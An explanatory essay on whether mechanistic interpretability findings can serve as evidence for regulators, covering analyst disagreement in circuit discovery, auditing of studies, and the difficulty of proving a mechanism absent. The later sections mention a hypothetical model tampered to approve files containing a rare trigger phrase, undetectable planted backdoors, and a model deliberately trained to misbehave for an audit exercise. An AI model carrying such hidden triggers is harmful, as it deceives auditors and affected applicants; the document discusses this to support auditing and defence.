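Evidence from inside a model is much more useful to an authority if another expert, with the same model and the same software, would reach the same conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this for circuits in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 156 main components and 32,491 connections between them. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

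Analysts have to make many choices when they look for a circuit. Mahale varied seven of them, taking every option from a published implementation and registering the plan before running the main experiment. The last column shows how often two analyses still disagreed when both made the same choice on that row:

| Choice | Options | Disagreement that remained |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure whether the circuit works | 4 | 59.4% |
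| How to disable a component | 7 | 70.1% |
| How to score connections | 7 | 70.2% |
| Where to set the cut-off for a circuit | 3 | 70.7% |
| How to alter the prompts for comparison | 4 | 70.9% |
| How to word the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Which random sample of prompts to use | 5 | 73.1% |

One of the seven scoring methods crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations of choices. Fewer than half of these, 7,561, produced a circuit that met the cut-off. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might include in its Annex IV documentation. A typical statement was that the behaviour depends on many components in the early layers.

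Mahale's main measure is the *flip rate*, the probability that two analyses picked at random lead to different statements. Suppose six of ten analyses point to the early layers and four to the late layers. Of the 45 possible pairs, 24 disagree, so the flip rate is 53%. In general,

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

where *n* is the number of analyses that lead to a given statement, *N* is the total, and the sum runs over all the statements. For GPT-2 small, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the analyses, attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers. The runner-up, with 28.5%, attributed it to a few components in the late layers.

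Mahale proposes that nobody should file a statement with a regulator unless at least 1 − α of the defensible analyses support it, where α is the share of dissenting analyses the regulator will tolerate. Even with α at 20%, a statement would need 80% support, about twice what the most common one had. Mahale also tested statements meant for an affected person under Article 86. The simplest version allowed only two possible statements, and the more common one still had only 72.9% support.

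Some of this disagreement arose because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. The two largest sizes make that average misleadingly low. At those sizes every analysis led to the same statement, but so did randomly chosen connections, because a circuit that large touches every component. When the statements were slightly more detailed, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed at each of the smaller sizes.

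The analysts were also describing different mechanisms, not one mechanism in different words. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on an example about 60% of the time, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right. But the circuits weren't meaningless, since statements based on the same number of randomly chosen connections disagreed more often, 42% of the time against 27% for the circuits.

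The study covers one small, old model and one task, and Mahale notes that the result could differ for larger models. A planned second experiment, on the model Pythia-160m, has not yet been run.

A bigger reservation is that Mahale tested statements that would be of little use to an authority. Knowing that a behaviour depends on the early layers wouldn't help a financial supervisor make decisions about the bank. A statement such as "neutralising information about sex changes the recommendation in 4% of files" would help. It might well be more stable too, because analysts could disagree about where the model represents the information and still find the same effect on decisions. Mahale's procedure could also test that statement, and a supplier ought to run it before putting the figure in its documentation.

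The procedure has a loophole because the company filing the statement also lists the analyses that count as defensible, with a citation for each. It could easily reach 80% by listing only settings that agree. A standards body would have to write the list instead, just as a regulator would be better placed than the bank to choose the reference applicants for Shapley values. The standards body would only need to decide which settings a competent analyst might use, not which one is correct.

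### Auditing the research itself

Agreement between analysts isn't enough, because they may all make the same mistake. In June 2026, Lan and colleagues called for the field to develop ways of auditing individual studies. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how neural networks carry out a mathematical operation. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

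Their proposal has three parts. Researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms on a shared platform, where others could comment on a study at any time after publication. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines for auditors. Software would trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on, so that everyone relying on the claim would learn if an assumption turned out to be false.

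A hypothetical audit shows what the guidelines might catch. A hospital uses a model to label short patient descriptions as urgent or not urgent, and researchers claim to have used activation patching to find the components responsible. The auditors obtain the exact model and data, check that the altered prompts are realistic, and reproduce the main results on new examples. These checks reveal no problems, but the auditors then notice that the researchers measured success only by the probability of the word "urgent".

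That measure can rise without any change in the decision. Suppose a patch raises the probability of "urgent" from 20% to 30%, while the probability of "not urgent" rises from 40% to 60% because other words become less likely. The study would record a gain of 10 points, yet "not urgent" would still be twice as likely as "urgent". When the auditors compare the two labels directly, several of the supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect. They conclude that the hospital can't rely on the study until somebody repeats it with a better measure.

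A supervisor couldn't use this system yet, because the platform has no community of users and the guidelines are only examples. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing an audit doesn't prove a study is right. But some of their checks need no new institution. If the bank's supplier submitted a mechanistic finding, the supervisor could already ask whether it holds across different prompts, whether the same method produces a similar finding in a model with random weights, and which results the supplier left out.

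### Why absence is harder to prove

One good experiment can show that a mechanism exists. If changing the activations that represent sex reverses the decision to refuse the applicant, and others can replicate the result, then an applicant's sex can cause the model to refuse them. Showing that no such mechanism exists is harder, because the bank would have to rule out every place it could be, every form it could take and every file that could trigger it.

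A failed search is weak evidence that a mechanism is absent. Researchers may have probed the wrong layer, or the model may represent sex in a form that a simple classifier can't detect. The features in a sparse autoencoder don't reconstruct the activations perfectly, and the mechanism could be in the part they miss.

Patching can also miss mechanisms. Lan and colleagues note that networks can contain redundant pathways that compensate when researchers disable one. If either of two connections is enough to carry the effect, disabling them one at a time will show nothing. Researchers could disable connections in pairs, but even GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs, and these tests would still miss the mechanism if it had three alternatives instead of two.

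Some mechanisms may also stay inactive during every test. Suppose someone tampered with the model so that it approves any file containing a certain rare phrase. Auditors who don't know the phrase are unlikely to try it. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some simple kinds of model a dishonest developer could plant a backdoor that no efficient test would find, even one with full access to the weights. Their proof doesn't cover today's language models, but it shows that having the weights doesn't guarantee that an inspector can find everything in them.

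Orgad and colleagues say that verifying that a model has no dangerous mechanisms is a largely unsolved problem, even when the model's weights are public. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, suggest that a regulator could examine a model built from traceable circuits and confirm that its decision rules comply with anti-discrimination norms. The same problem undermines this proposal, one of the more ambitious in the field, because confirming compliance requires showing that no part of the model discriminates. Sengupta and colleagues, who work at an AI company, acknowledge the risk of "explanation theater", in which a persuasive account of a model creates false confidence in its safety.

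Under EU law on sex discrimination in services, an applicant who sues a bank must first show facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the bank must then prove that there was none. A mechanistic finding could help the applicant with the first step but would help the bank much less with the second.

The bank would do better to make a limited claim. Suppose it draws 3,000 loan files at random, neutralises the information about sex in each, and finds that no recommendation changes. It can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of similar files would give a different result. An authority can check this claim if the method really does neutralise the information, which the bank can verify by applying the patch to cases where sex is known to matter. The bank should state that the claim doesn't cover unusual files or deliberate tampering.

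### Partial evidence as a lead

Findings that fall well short of proof can still help auditors, mainly by showing them where to look. Orgad and colleagues argue that even partial insights can rule out hypotheses and guide the design of solutions.

Suppose the bank's model treats women unfairly in one file in 10,000. An auditor who picked 3,000 files at random and tested each with the applicant's sex changed would expect to find 0.3 unfair decisions, and so would probably find none. Suppose also that a feature inside the model is unusually active on files that mention career breaks, and that the decision is unfair in one in 50 of those files. Testing 3,000 of them should reveal about 60 unfair decisions.

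It wouldn't matter much if another autoencoder failed to produce the same feature, or if the feature's label were slightly wrong, because the proof comes from comparing decisions. A misleading feature would only waste some tests. Mahale's 80% threshold would therefore be too strict for a lead, although it is reasonable for a statement that an authority has to accept without checking.

There is some direct evidence that clues from inside a model help investigators. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Agents with natural language autoencoders did better than those with the comparison methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. In that exercise the right answer was known, so the agents' conclusions could be checked against it. An auditor of the bank's model has no known answer to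 check against, but can test each suspicion on real decisions.

Auditors should be more careful with negative results. If the supplier reports that its probes found no sign of sex in the activations, the auditor should still run the random tests, because a badly chosen probe would also have found nothing.
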